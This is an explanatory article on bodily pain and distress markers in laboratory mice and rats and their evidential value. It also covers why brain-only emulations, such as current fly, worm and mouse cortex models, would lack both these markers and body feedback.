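# Heart rate, stress hormones, temperature and weight as pain markers, and what a brain emulation without a body loses

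## Pain markers, body signals and brain-only emulations

Pain markers are measurable changes in an animal's body that researchers use as evidence of pain or distress. For laboratory mice and rats, the usual ones include heart rate, the stress hormone corticosterone, body temperature, food intake, body weight and some measures of immune activity. All of them depend on organs outside the brain. A brain-only emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics but has no heart, adrenal glands, metabolism or immune system. Nobody has yet built one of a mouse, but neuroscientists are working towards it, and some philosophers think such a model might suffer. If it did, researchers could not detect it with the usual markers. The model would also lack the signals that a living brain constantly receives from its organs, which might change what it feels.

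### From the wound to the brain

In *The Predictive Accuracy of Methods Commonly Used for Evaluating Animal Distress*, Leitner, Thämlitz and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from ten mouse studies. In two of these, surgeons performed an ordinary laboratory operation, placing a transmitter inside each mouse's abdomen and stitching its electrodes to chest and belly muscles.

The scalpel excites nociceptors, sensory neurons that turn intense pressure, heat or chemical irritation into electrical signals. These signals enter the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord, where a network of local neurons strengthens or weakens them before they travel to the brain along several parallel tracts. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) describes relays including the parabrachial complex in the brainstem, where certain cells act as an alarm for many kinds of threat. The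 complex connects directly to the amygdala, which helps give pain its emotional force, and through the thalamus to the insula, a region of cortex that combines input from the outside world and the internal organs.

All of this is nociception, the nervous system's detection and processing of actual or threatened tissue damage. It can happen without the mouse feeling anything. The mouse is under anaesthetic during the operation, and *The Consciousness of Pain* notes that researchers have detected nociceptive signals in anaesthetised human patients. Pain is something felt. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as an unpleasant experience, both sensory and emotional, that comes with real or threatened injury to the body's tissues or is like the experience of such an injury. The association's notes to the 2020 version of this definition say that activity in sensory neurons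 is not enough to establish pain, and that a human or animal unable to communicate may still be in pain. People can also feel pain without nociception in the body part that hurts, as when someone with phantom limb pain feels it in a missing limb.

Even within the brain, detecting harm and minding it are partly separate. Van Strien and Hollmann cite an experiment in which researchers silenced a set of amygdala cells in mice. The mice still detected harmful stimuli, but they showed less of the behaviour that goes with the unpleasantness of pain.

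Distress is a wider term than pain. It means a negative state in which an animal can no longer cope with what is happening to it. Leitner and colleagues list pain, disease and poor housing among its possible causes. A mouse with a sore belly may be in pain without being in distress if it eats, builds its nest and recovers. Affective state is a wider term still. It means how good or bad, and how aroused, an animal or person feels, so it covers both calm contentment and panic.

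Nobody can observe these feelings directly in a mouse. *Addressing Pain for a Proper Rehabilitation Process*, a review about patients with severe disorders of consciousness, divides emotional experience into the subjective feeling, its outward expression, the accompanying thoughts, and a physiological component such as heart rate. In this division, a pain marker belongs to the physiological component, and an observer uses it to infer the subjective feeling.

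### From the brain to the organs

When the mouse wakes, its brain is already changing its body by two main routes.

The faster one is the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels, gut and glands. Its sympathetic branch raises heart rate through nerves that run to the heart and through the adrenal medulla, the core of the adrenal gland, which releases adrenaline and noradrenaline into the blood. *The Bidirectional Interaction Between NF‐κB and Glucocorticoid Receptor* describes this as the "fight or flight" response, with higher blood pressure, a faster pulse and a rapid release of stored energy. The parasympathetic branch slows the pulse, mainly through the vagus nerve. Heart rate and heart rate variability both depend on the balance between the two branches. Researchers use heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, as a rough index of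 autonomic control. Adrenaline also promotes heat production, which is one reason a frightened or injured animal's temperature can change.

The slower route is the stress axis, a chain of hormones. *Chronic Social Stress and Immune Dysregulation* sets out its steps:

1. Cells in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, secrete corticotropin-releasing hormone into a private set of blood vessels that leads to the pituitary gland.
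2. The front part of the pituitary responds by secreting a second hormone, ACTH, into the general circulation.
3. ACTH reaches the outer layer of the adrenal glands, which produce corticosterone in rodents and cortisol in humans.
4. Corticosterone acts on metabolism, the heart and blood vessels, and the immune system. It also acts back on the hypothalamus and pituitary, where it damps the first two steps and so brings the response to an end.

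Brain cell activity that makes an organ change, as in the first of these steps, is a command signal. The marker appears after the organ responds, and the delay varies greatly between markers.

Heart rate can change within seconds, but corticosterone takes minutes. In the rat study *Intergenerational Sex-Specific Transmission of Maternal Social Experience*, experimenters therefore drew blood within one to two minutes of putting each animal in a restraint tube, before the procedure itself could raise the hormone. Ten minutes of restraint is enough for a marked rise in mice, according to *Hypothalamic-Pituitary-Adrenal Axis Abnormalities in Response to Deletion of 11β-HSD1 is Strain-Dependent*. In *Stress induced a shift from dorsal hippocampus to prefrontal cortex*, unstressed mice had about 34 nanograms of corticosterone per millilitre of blood. Mice exposed to a brief stress had about 50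 after 15 minutes and 89 after an hour, and by two hours the difference from unstressed animals was no longer statistically significant.

Food intake and weight respond even more slowly. If a mouse eats less this afternoon, the drop can be measured from the food left in its hopper by evening and from its weight tomorrow. Leitner and colleagues therefore weighed their mice one day, about one week and about two weeks after surgery. The direction of the change also varies. *Stress and the Immune System* reports that acute stress tends to suppress appetite, whereas chronic stress often increases the desire for fatty, energy-rich food. Each marker therefore covers a different period. Weight can reflect a bad day but changes too slowly to reflect a bad minute, and a pulse taken at noon doesn't show how the animal was the night before. How accurately the markers identify animals in pain or distress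 is a separate question that depends on the procedure and its severity.

### From the organs back to the brain

The changed organs then send signals back to the brain and alter it, a process called body feedback. Stretch-sensitive nerve endings in the large arteries respond to the pressure of each heartbeat, and the vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem. *Immunoception* says the nervous system also monitors the temperature, stretching and contraction of the internal organs in this way, as well as levels of nutrients, gases and toxins.

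Some of the feedback travels in the blood, including corticosterone, which enters the brain and affects learning, memory and mood. It acts there through two kinds of receptor. One binds the hormone ten times as tightly as the other and is thought to be largely occupied even in an unstressed animal, according to *Interindividual and sex differences in resilience and vulnerability to post-traumatic stress disorder*. The experimenters who traced the two-hour curve in mouse blood also sampled fluid inside the brain and found raised corticosterone in the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, areas involved in memory and the control of behaviour, from 15 to 90 minutes after the stress.

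Interoception is the brain's sensing and interpretation of the body's internal condition. Some researchers define it more broadly. Ueno, Kimura and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of interoception in emotion, cognition, and mental health*, include the regulation of bodily signals as well as their detection, and mention recent definitions that include hormones and the immune system. *Gastrointestinal Interoception in Eating Disorders* gives the reason for the broader definition, which is that the brain appears to hold expectations about the body. These expectations shape how the brain processes incoming signals, and the signals in turn correct the expectations. So in the mouse, the brain and organs form a closed loop in which the brain's commands change the body and those changes alter the brain's next input.

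### Emulation, simulation and the missing body

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation", which many people use interchangeably, following a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation matches the target system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but may produce them by any means. An emulation produces them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or find none.

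A program could learn from recordings of injured mice to output a realistic heart rate for any given wound. That would be a simulation of the marker, and it could be accurate even if nothing inside the program resembled an amygdala or pain. An emulation is a more serious candidate for feeling something because it is supposed to produce its outputs for the same reasons that a mouse does.

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain, a definition that sets no requirement for other organs. They leave open whether a faithful emulation must include the entire body or can isolate the brain, and they list hormones among the factors that could prove necessary. Their outline of the work includes an embodiment stage, at which modellers would have to encode body-wide signals such as hormones, as well as light and sound.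 As of September 2025, models still largely omitted neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole populations of neurons respond, and work on the mouse was at the proof-of-concept stage.

An emulation that is literally brain-only breaks the loop between the mouse's brain and body in several places. The nociceptors and the dorsal horn lie outside the brain, so no wound can produce the incoming signal, and someone has to supply it artificially. The model may include the hypothalamic cells that secrete corticotropin-releasing hormone, but it has no pituitary to receive the hormone, so the stress axis stops at its first step. Sympathetic commands leave the brainstem but have no body to act on.

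### A lost reading and a lost input

A brain-only emulation has no pulse to count or blood to sample, so an observer can't measure its heart rate or stress hormones. The emulated brain also receives no heartbeat, hormone or hunger signals from a body. Either loss can occur without the other.

Experimenters can miss a hormone response even in a living rat. In *Protective effects of cannabidiol against acute stress*, experimenters restrained female rats for an hour and took blood 90 minutes after the restraint began. Corticosterone did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The experimenters point out that the hormone usually peaks between 30 and 60 minutes, so it may have risen and fallen before they took the sample. If so, the hormone reached the rats' brains as usual, but the experimenters took blood too late to detect the rise.

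For the opposite case, suppose a drug blocks the corticosterone receptors in a mouse's brain. A blood sample would still show the hormone, probably at a higher level than before because the drug also weakens the feedback that normally ends the stress response, but the hormone would have much less effect on the brain.

The same two cases arise in software. A researcher could record the activity of an emulation's hypothalamic cells and calculate how much corticosterone a real mouse would have released. This would give the observer an estimate, but the emulated brain would still receive no signals from a body. Or the researcher could feed the emulation a recording of another mouse's heartbeat and hormone levels. The brain would then have an input, but the recording would not show how the emulation is doing, because the emulation's own commands did not produce it. Repairing both losses would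 require a simulated body that responds to the emulation's commands and sends the results back.

The lost input from the body is probably harder to replace than the lost readings. Experimenters can inspect every neuron in an emulation, which they can't do in a live mouse, so command signals might stand in for some of the missing readings. But a calm mouse has a steady heartbeat and enough corticosterone to occupy many of the hormone's receptors, so setting the missing inputs to zero would not reproduce its brain state. A brain with neither is in a state that never occurs in a healthy mouse, and it is far from obvious what it would feel, if anything.

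### Why anyone would look for distress in software

Some modellers see no reason to look for signs of pain in a simulated brain. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Jung and colleagues, who used a supercomputer to simulate brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. They remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limitations.

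The best-known argument for more caution comes from Sandberg, then a philosopher at Oxford and previously a computational neuroscientist. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for the treatment of virtual animals. Researchers should suppose that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Sandberg told Live Science (*Uploading the Mind*) that there would probably be no agreement on whether software can suffer and "no easy way to prove it", and therefore recommended erring on the side of safety, perhaps by giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the model.

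The proposal is a rule for acting under uncertainty and does not require showing that emulations feel anything. Critics can still reply that the chance that they do is too small to matter. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports an argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware of neurons, such as the way they pass information between electrical and chemical form. In that case, a model that copies only the pattern of connections and firing might feel nothing, with or without a body. Sandberg accepts that whether emulation succeeds depends on unsettled philosophical questions like this one.

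Anyone who adopts the principle needs to be able to tell when an emulated mouse is suffering, at least to know when to give the virtual painkiller. Sandberg suggested that one could simply ask an emulated human. An emulated mouse cannot answer, and Chomanski thinks consciousness would be even harder to establish in animal emulations than in humanlike ones. Laboratories partly make up for real mice's inability to answer by using bodily markers of pain, which a brain-only emulation lacks.

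The "original" whose treatment Sandberg takes as the standard is a whole mouse, but a brain-only emulation copies just one of its organs. The analogy still holds if body feedback contributes little to pain and distress. If it contributes a great deal, the emulation may not have the mouse's mental properties, and care modelled on the mouse's could treat pain that is absent or overlook a disturbance caused by the missing organs.

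## What the emulations built so far leave out

No brain-only emulation of a mouse exists, but modellers have built working models of fly brains, part of a worm's nervous system and pieces of mouse cortex. Some of these models have simulated bodies with legs or muscles. None of the models described below has a heart, a hormone gland or a gut, so none could show the markers that laboratories measure in mice.

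### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a virtual fruit fly that follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to brush dust from its antennae, walks on and begins to eat. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company mainly combined parts that other groups had published. The brain is a model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections based on a map of a real fly's brain. Each neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total, which decays over time, passes a threshold. The body has 87 joints and a shape based on an X-ray scan of a fly, and a physics engine calculates how it moves.

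In Eon Systems' fly emulation, the simulated brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Virtual dust or sugar activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates its response. The program then reads a few output neurons that help real flies turn, walk, groom or feed, and uses their activity to steer controllers that imitate those movements. The resulting movement changes what the fly senses next. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The emulation uses only a few of them, and Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly each one affects movement.

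The company compares this shortcut to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. This may predict the car's path well, but it wouldn't show that the engine was overheating. Similarly, an emulation that takes this shortcut wouldn't show changes in heart rate, temperature or stress hormones.

A physics engine tracks positions, speeds, forces and contacts, and has no variable for pulse, hormone levels or stored sugar. When the virtual fly eats, a motor neuron extends its proboscis (the feeding tube), but no food enters a gut and the body gains no weight. Eon Systems acknowledges that internal state and hormonal changes are "largely missing", and notes that hunger, arousal and mating state all change how a real fly responds to the same taste. An experimenter couldn't use loss of appetite as a pain marker in this fly, because nothing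 in the model makes it more or less hungry.

Brain and body form a closed loop for taste and touch, but not for the internal organs. Even the fly's gait would be a doubtful sign of injury, because the controllers learned to walk by copying real flies and the company describes no sensor that would signal leg damage to the brain.

The brain model also has gaps. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that Shiu's team fitted just one number, a global scale for the strength of all connections. They set it so that strongly activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a proboscis motor neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. In a real fly, octopamine, which does much of what noradrenaline does in mammals, can put the whole brain into a different state. It can't do this in the model, because the cells that release octopamine, dopamine and serotonin are all treated as ordinary excitatory neurons.

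The model's neurons are also silent until something stimulates them. A living brain regulates its organs continuously, and changes in heart rate are measured from a resting level, but the model has no resting level of command signals for comparison. It still got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. A model can evidently predict short reflexes without hormones or a resting state, but that success is weak evidence about whether it could reproduce hours of distress.

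Eon Systems announced the work with the words "We've uploaded a fruit fly". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disputes that claim but calls the engineering useful. It also notes that the company's own technical account claims much less.

### The male fly map and its demonstrations

The Shiu model leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps both the brain and the nerve cord. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. Because the nerve cord contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings, modellers can now follow a signal from the brain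 almost to the muscle.

Within days, programmers had connected simulations of the map to Doom, Super Mario 64, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Some people online worried that somebody was torturing a virtual fly. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one track and could not play others, so it makes little use of what it sees. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the wiring, or adjust the wiring itself until the fly performs, so the map contributes little to the result.

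Mineault also states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His technical points support a narrower conclusion, that the fly's wiring mostly doesn't explain the behaviour in the videos. They don't settle what a more faithful model would feel, but they do show that skilful play is poor evidence of a faithful model. The wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong or quick each connection is, or the electrical properties of each neuron.

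At least one project does send signals back from a body. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 of a fly's neurons that receives vision from a webcam and uses its motor neurons to drive a small walking machine. The machine's motion sensors and actual motor speeds then feed the simulated fly's senses of balance and leg position. These signals cover only posture and movement, so a change such as the battery running flat would not affect the simulated fly.

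In the Doom project, the programmer added something closer to a pain signal. When the player's character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as a training signal, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026). In real flies, cells of this group carry punishment signals during learning. In the emulation, the game triggers the signal directly, with no injured tissue before it and no change in heart rate or hormones after it. Activity in the two cells is not independent evidence of distress, because the program itself switches them on.

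A fly model can include the cells that release hormones and still leave out everything the hormones do. LIMES Institute's *The complete central nervous system connectome of the fruit fly* reports that a separate map, of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, includes neurons that release hormones and sensory neurons that help to maintain the animal's internal state. Insects have no hypothalamus, but biologists often compare the hormone-releasing cells in the upper part of the fly brain with it, and the feeding circuits lower down with the brainstem. A hormone travels in the body fluid to any cell with the right receptor, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that maps made by electron microscopy lack data on where the receptors are.

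### A worm without its chemical signals

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and modellers have worked on it for decades. The most complete model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 of the neurons in fine detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles. Brain, body and surroundings form a closed loop, and the simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. OpenWorm, an older and broader project, had sent signals from the neurons to the body but not yet from the body to the neurons.

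BAAIWorm has no gut, fat or hormones. It also lacks neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that often act at a distance from the cell that releases them. No worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed up to September 2025 included neuropeptides. This is a large omission because the worm's genes encode more than 300 of them. When experimenters stimulated single neurons and watched the rest of the worm's head, signals often took routes the wiring map didn't predict, because some chemical signals bypass the synapses. If wiring alone isn't enough to understand the worm's 300 neurons, it probably isn't enough for the 70 million in a mouse.

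### Mouse models cover the cortex

Modellers have so far built parts of the mouse brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the example of a column of visual cortex with about 50,000 neurons, which the Allen Institute for Brain Science modelled in 2020. The institute surrounded the detailed column with 179,000 simpler neurons so that it would not have an artificial edge. A separate module supplies the signals that would normally arrive from the eyes through the thalamus. In rats, the Swiss Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of the cortex that handles touch. In late 2025, a Japanese and American team reported a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku.

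All of these models leave out the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which contain the cells that trigger the release of stress hormones and set the heart rate. So the models lack even the brain signals that control these markers, and adding more cortex wouldn't supply them. The fly models do include rough equivalents of those regions.

A model could pass the 90 percent threshold for a whole brain without including the hypothalamus or brainstem. Zanichelli and colleagues give the mouse brain roughly 70 million neurons, with about 52 million in the cerebellum, 8.6 million in the neocortex and 7.2 million in the olfactory bulb. A model of just these three regions would have nearly 68 million neurons, well above the threshold. Anyone looking for distress in an emulation therefore needs to know which neurons it has as well as how many.

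### How the 2025 report scores neuromodulation

Zanichelli and colleagues rate each feature of a brain model on a four-level scale. For neuromodulation, a model at the lowest level has no such signalling. The second level requires a single system, such as dopamine, the third requires several interacting systems, and the fourth requires interacting systems with feedback. The Shiu model seems to belong at the lowest level, since it contains dopamine and serotonin cells but gives them no modulating effect. No model in the report scores highly on every feature.

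The report's scale has no separate column for hormones and doesn't require a heart, a gland or an energy store. The report leaves hormones to the embodiment stage and doesn't explain how to encode them. A brain-only emulation could in principle reach the top level for neuromodulation with chemical systems that lie entirely inside the brain. The report's estimates of the computing power needed for a mouse brain also leave out neuromodulation, so a model with hormones would need more.

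Zanichelli and colleagues set out the arguments over whether an emulation needs its original body chemistry. One side holds that hormones and metabolites constantly alter the brain's state and what a person experiences. The other replies that moods and hormonal influences are temporary, while memories and personality lie in the brain's lasting structure, and that people remain themselves after losing limbs or receiving new organs.

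That reply may be right about personal identity, but pain and distress are themselves passing states. An emulated person without an adrenal gland might keep their memories and still feel quite different under stress. Schons, one of the report's two first authors, lists hormones among the things any viable brain emulation must model, and says no existing model has everything on the list.

### Which markers a fly or a worm could show

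Adding organs to the fly and worm models would not supply all of the rodent markers, because the real animals don't have them all.

The fly has a heart rate to measure, since it has a tube-shaped heart along its back, but the worm has no heart or blood vessels. Neither animal makes corticosterone. The fly has octopamine, as well as hormones that release stored energy and a brain hormone related to the one that starts the mammalian stress axis. An experimenter could measure these, but they would be new markers that needed their own tests. Immune measures would also need their own tests, because flies and worms have inborn defences against infection but no antibodies.

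Body temperature is of little use in flies or worms because it follows the surroundings. Behaviour may be more useful, since hungry flies often choose cooler places and well-fed flies warmer ones, as Zanichelli and colleagues mention. Food intake and energy stores carry over best, because both animals eat, store fat and lose it when they starve, although weighing a single one-millimetre worm is hardly practical. It is also unclear whether any of these changes would be evidence of distress, because it is much less certain that a fly or a worm can feel distress than that a mouse can.

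The larval zebrafish would make a closer test because it has a heart, a hypothalamus and a stress axis that releases cortisol. The embodied model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, simZFish, has seven body segments and two cameras for eyes, and it can hold its position in moving water by sight. But it was built to study swimming, and its body has no organs either.

The table compares the main fly, worm and mouse models.

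| Model | Simulated or physical body | Hypothalamus and brainstem, or equivalents | Heart | Hormones | Energy store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems' fly | 87 joints | Rough equivalents, as wiring only | Missing | Largely missing | Missing |
| *Fly Rig Anatomy* | Walking machine | Rough equivalents, as wiring only | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| BAAIWorm | Soft body with 96 muscles | No close equivalent in the animal | None in the animal | Missing | Missing |
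| Allen Institute's mouse visual cortex | None | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Whole mouse cortex on Fugaku | None | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

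## How well the markers detect pain and distress in living rodents

An emulation's lack of the usual pain markers matters more if those markers work well in real rodents. To test a marker, researchers usually perform a procedure that would hurt a person, look for a bodily change, and see whether a painkiller prevents the change.

### Surgery with and without painkillers

Arras, Rettich and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of post-laparotomy pain in laboratory mice by telemetric recording*, took this approach to mild and moderate pain, which mice tend to hide when a person is in the room. Each of their 26 male mice carried a transmitter in the abdomen and had recovered from the implantation for eight weeks. A receiver under the cage picked up heart rate, temperature and movement with nobody present.

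The operation was minor and took no more than seven minutes. Surgeons made a cut less than half a centimetre long in the lower abdomen of each anaesthetised mouse, tied and cut one of its two sperm ducts, and closed the wound. Of the mice operated on, eight received no painkiller, eight received carprofen and eight flunixin. Three control groups of eight had the anaesthetic and injections but no operation. Some mice took part in more than one experiment, at least two weeks apart.

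Over the next three days, the posture, coat, breathing and movement of the mice looked normal to observers in every group, and the transmitters showed that the untreated mice were about as active as before. But for the first 24 hours, their hearts beat faster than before the operation and their heart rate variability was lower. Their heart rate was also raised during the second day's light period. The untreated mice ate less for two days and weighed less for three. After one day, six of the eight had no proper nest, compared with one of eight in each group that had surgery with a painkiller.

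Temperature was little help in detecting pain. It rose by up to 0.5°C in the untreated mice, but it also rose in mice that had surgery with carprofen and in controls that had no surgery. Arras and colleagues call it "relatively uninformative", although they used it to rule out a serious infection.

These results are good evidence that an untreated wound can speed up a mouse's heart while the mouse looks well. They are weaker evidence that a painkiller prevents the change, because Arras and colleagues compared each group with its own baseline rather than with the other groups. One group can show a significant rise and another a non-significant rise even if the two hardly differ, especially with eight mice in each. Mice that had surgery with flunixin still had a raised heart rate on the first night, and flunixin also lowered heart rate variability in mice that had no operation.

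One of the two variability measures, the average time between beats, also adds less than it seems to, because it is heart rate in another form. Only the other, the standard deviation of those intervals, describes how much they vary.

Carprofen and flunixin also reduce inflammation, not only pain. Inflammation can itself affect the heart and appetite, so the drugs might have kept both normal partly by reducing it. Pain is still the most natural explanation for a faster heart rate, a smaller appetite and a ruined nest together, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of pain from those of inflammation.

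### Conflicting results for the heart

Two years earlier, Goecke, Awad and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Postoperative Analgesics in Mice Using Telemetry*, had found no such changes after a similar operation. They made a half-centimetre cut in the flank of female mice, drew out the ovaries for 30 seconds and put them back. In the six mice that received no painkiller, heart rate, blood pressure, food intake and weight did not change significantly from the day before.

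Goecke and colleagues suggest that the operation may have hurt too little or in the wrong way to affect the heart, or that pain may not raise the pulse in this strain of mouse. Arras and colleagues suggest another explanation. Goecke's team put the mice into fresh cages after surgery, and exploring a new cage makes a mouse more active and speeds up its heart. That could hide differences between groups, but it wouldn't explain why the untreated mice showed no rise over the day before. Six mice may also have been too few to detect a modest effect.

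The control groups in this experiment are more informative than the main result. Four mice that had the anaesthetic but no operation had a faster heart rate for the next six hours, so a fast pulse soon after surgery may come from the anaesthetic. Three doses of the opioid painkiller buprenorphine, again without surgery, made mice eat less and lose weight. Buprenorphine alone also slowed the heart. A laboratory that gives buprenorphine after an operation could therefore mistake the weight loss it causes for a sign of pain, or the slower heart rate for pain relief. Goecke and colleagues used a high dose, but they concluded that food intake and weight were not accurate indicators of pain.

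In rats, heart rate variability has moved in the opposite direction. Charlet, Rodeau and Poisbeau reported in *The Journal of Pain* in 2011 that abdominal surgery raised both heart rate and its variability. For up to ten days, the rats also reacted to normally painless light touches near the scar. When the surgeons injected the local anaesthetic ropivacaine around the cut during the operation, neither the sensitivity nor the heart changes appeared.

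Ropivacaine provides a better test of pain than an anti-inflammatory drug does, because it works mainly by blocking nerve signals from the wound. According to *Radiotelemetric and Symptomatic Evaluation of Pain in the Rat After Laparotomy*, a summary of the experiment by the transmitters' maker, Data Sciences International, the researchers also injected some rats at a distant site to check for effects on the rest of the body. They had no heart recordings from before surgery, because the transmitter was implanted during the same operation, so they used recordings from 15 days afterwards as the normal values.

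The disagreement over variability may come from how the two teams measured it. Arras and colleagues used the overall spread of the intervals within each 30-second recording. Charlet and colleagues used measures of how much each interval differs from the one before, which mainly reflect the fast-acting parasympathetic nerves. The studies also differed in species, type of baseline and time since surgery. Whatever the reason, an observer with only a variability reading wouldn't know whether a high or a low value is the warning sign.

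### Corticosterone in blood and droppings

Corticosterone has a clearer relation to the severity of a procedure. Kumstel, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Grading Distress of Different Animal Models for Gastrointestinal Diseases*, measured it in male mice 30, 60, 120 and 240 minutes after four procedures, with only three to five mice at each time point. Two procedures were operations, one to tie off the bile duct, which damages the liver, and one to inject cancer cells into the pancreas. The other two were injections of carbon tetrachloride, to damage the liver, and cerulein, to inflame the pancreas. An observer also scored each mouse's distress from its weight, general health and behaviour.

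The table gives the middle half of the corticosterone readings at 30 minutes, converted to nanograms per millilitre.

| Procedure | Mouse strain | Average distress score at 30 minutes | Corticosterone at 30 minutes | Last time point with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying off the bile duct | BALB/c | 5 | 422–479 | 240 minutes |
| Carbon tetrachloride injection | BALB/c | 2 | 246–421 | 120 minutes |
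| Cancer cells into the pancreas | C57BL/6J | 2 | 208–225 | 120 minutes |
| Cerulein injections | C57BL/6J | 0.75 | 209–288 | 60 minutes |

The procedure with the highest distress score also produced the largest and longest rise in corticosterone. Across 17 mice, the rank correlation between corticosterone level and distress score was 0.67, where 1 would mean that the mice ranked in the same order on both measures.

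Some of this agreement may come from the choice of mouse strains. BALB/c mice tend to have higher and longer corticosterone responses than C57BL/6J mice, and the researchers used BALB/c mice for both liver procedures. Within the C57BL/6J strain, the operation and the cerulein injections produced similar corticosterone levels at 30 minutes despite their different distress scores, and only the duration of the response differed. The observer also knew which procedure each mouse had undergone, which may have influenced the scores.

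Much milder events raise corticosterone too. An injection of salt solution raised it within 30 minutes, and Kumstel and colleagues cite earlier work in which handling alone raised it within 15. Kumstel's team lifted its mice by the tail. In an experiment described by Hylander, Repasky and Sexton (2022) in *Using Mice to Model Human Disease*, this raised corticosterone more than scooping mice up in cupped hands.

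A high corticosterone level doesn't show that the experience was unpleasant. Corticosterone rises in extreme pleasure as well as extreme fear, according to *Evaluation of the neutrophil:lymphocyte ratio as an indicator of chronic distress* (Hickman, 2017), and Kumstel and colleagues list sexual arousal among the causes. The level also rises every afternoon before the mice become active. It differs between males and females too, and the National Academies' *Recognition and Alleviation of Distress in Laboratory Animals* (2008) says researchers need to take this into account.

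After surgery, corticosterone can rise without the brain triggering it, because injured tissue releases the immune signal interleukin-6, which can act directly on the adrenal glands. This may be one reason the hormone stays high longer after operations than after a short period of restraint.

Measuring the breakdown products of corticosterone in droppings avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to hold the mouse and a day's droppings average out brief peaks. Xie, Kordt and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Ability of Methods Depicting Distress of Tumor-Bearing Mice*, injected human cancer cells under the skin of 18 mice. In nine of them the tumours grew to more than 1,000 cubic millimetres, and in the other nine they stayed below 300. The measure distinguished mice with large tumours very well from the same mice before the injection, but it did not do so for mice with small tumours.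 It may miss mild distress, or small tumours may cause none.

In the same experiment, mice with large tumours did not get lighter, because the growing tumour offset the loss of other tissue. When Xie and colleagues subtracted the tumour's estimated weight, body weight became a good indicator as well.

### Temperature and white blood cells

Stress can raise an animal's core temperature, an effect called stress-induced hyperthermia. It also reduces blood flow to the skin and extremities, so these can cool. *Infrared Thermography in the Study of Animals' Emotional Responses* (Travain and Valsecchi, 2021) reviewed 55 papers that used heat-sensitive cameras to record such changes in various species. Of these, 52 reported a change in temperature, but 27 of the 52 had no clear hypothesis, which makes it easier to interpret almost any change as an emotional response.

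The direction of a change in skin temperature is a poor guide to whether an experience is good or bad. In one experiment in the review, macaques' noses cooled within 30 seconds when a person stood close to them. In another, macaques' faces cooled while they ate an insect. When the loser of a fight between pigs retreated, the skin of both animals cooled by a similar amount. These results suggest that skin temperature follows arousal more closely than distress.

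A rise in core temperature after surgery is just as ambiguous. Stress-induced hyperthermia and fever are different, but they probably involve some of the same neurons in the hypothalamus, and a thermometer can't distinguish them. In an earlier conference paper on the rat operation, *Improvement of postoperative pain by ropivacaine* (2008), Charlet's team reports that the rats' temperature stayed high for seven to ten days. The local anaesthetic prevented the fast pulse and the sensitivity to touch but had no effect on temperature. The team concluded that the healing wound, not pain, kept the temperature high, which fits the result in Arras's mice.

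The most common immune marker in this literature is the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell. When corticosterone stays high, neutrophils tend to increase and lymphocytes may decrease, so the ratio rises. Hickman exposed 12 mice to a week of mild daily stress, including swimming, heat, shaking and restraint, and left another 12 undisturbed. The stressed mice had a significantly higher ratio and spent less time on the exposed arms of a raised maze, a common sign of anxiety in mice. Stress raised corticosterone significantly only in the males.

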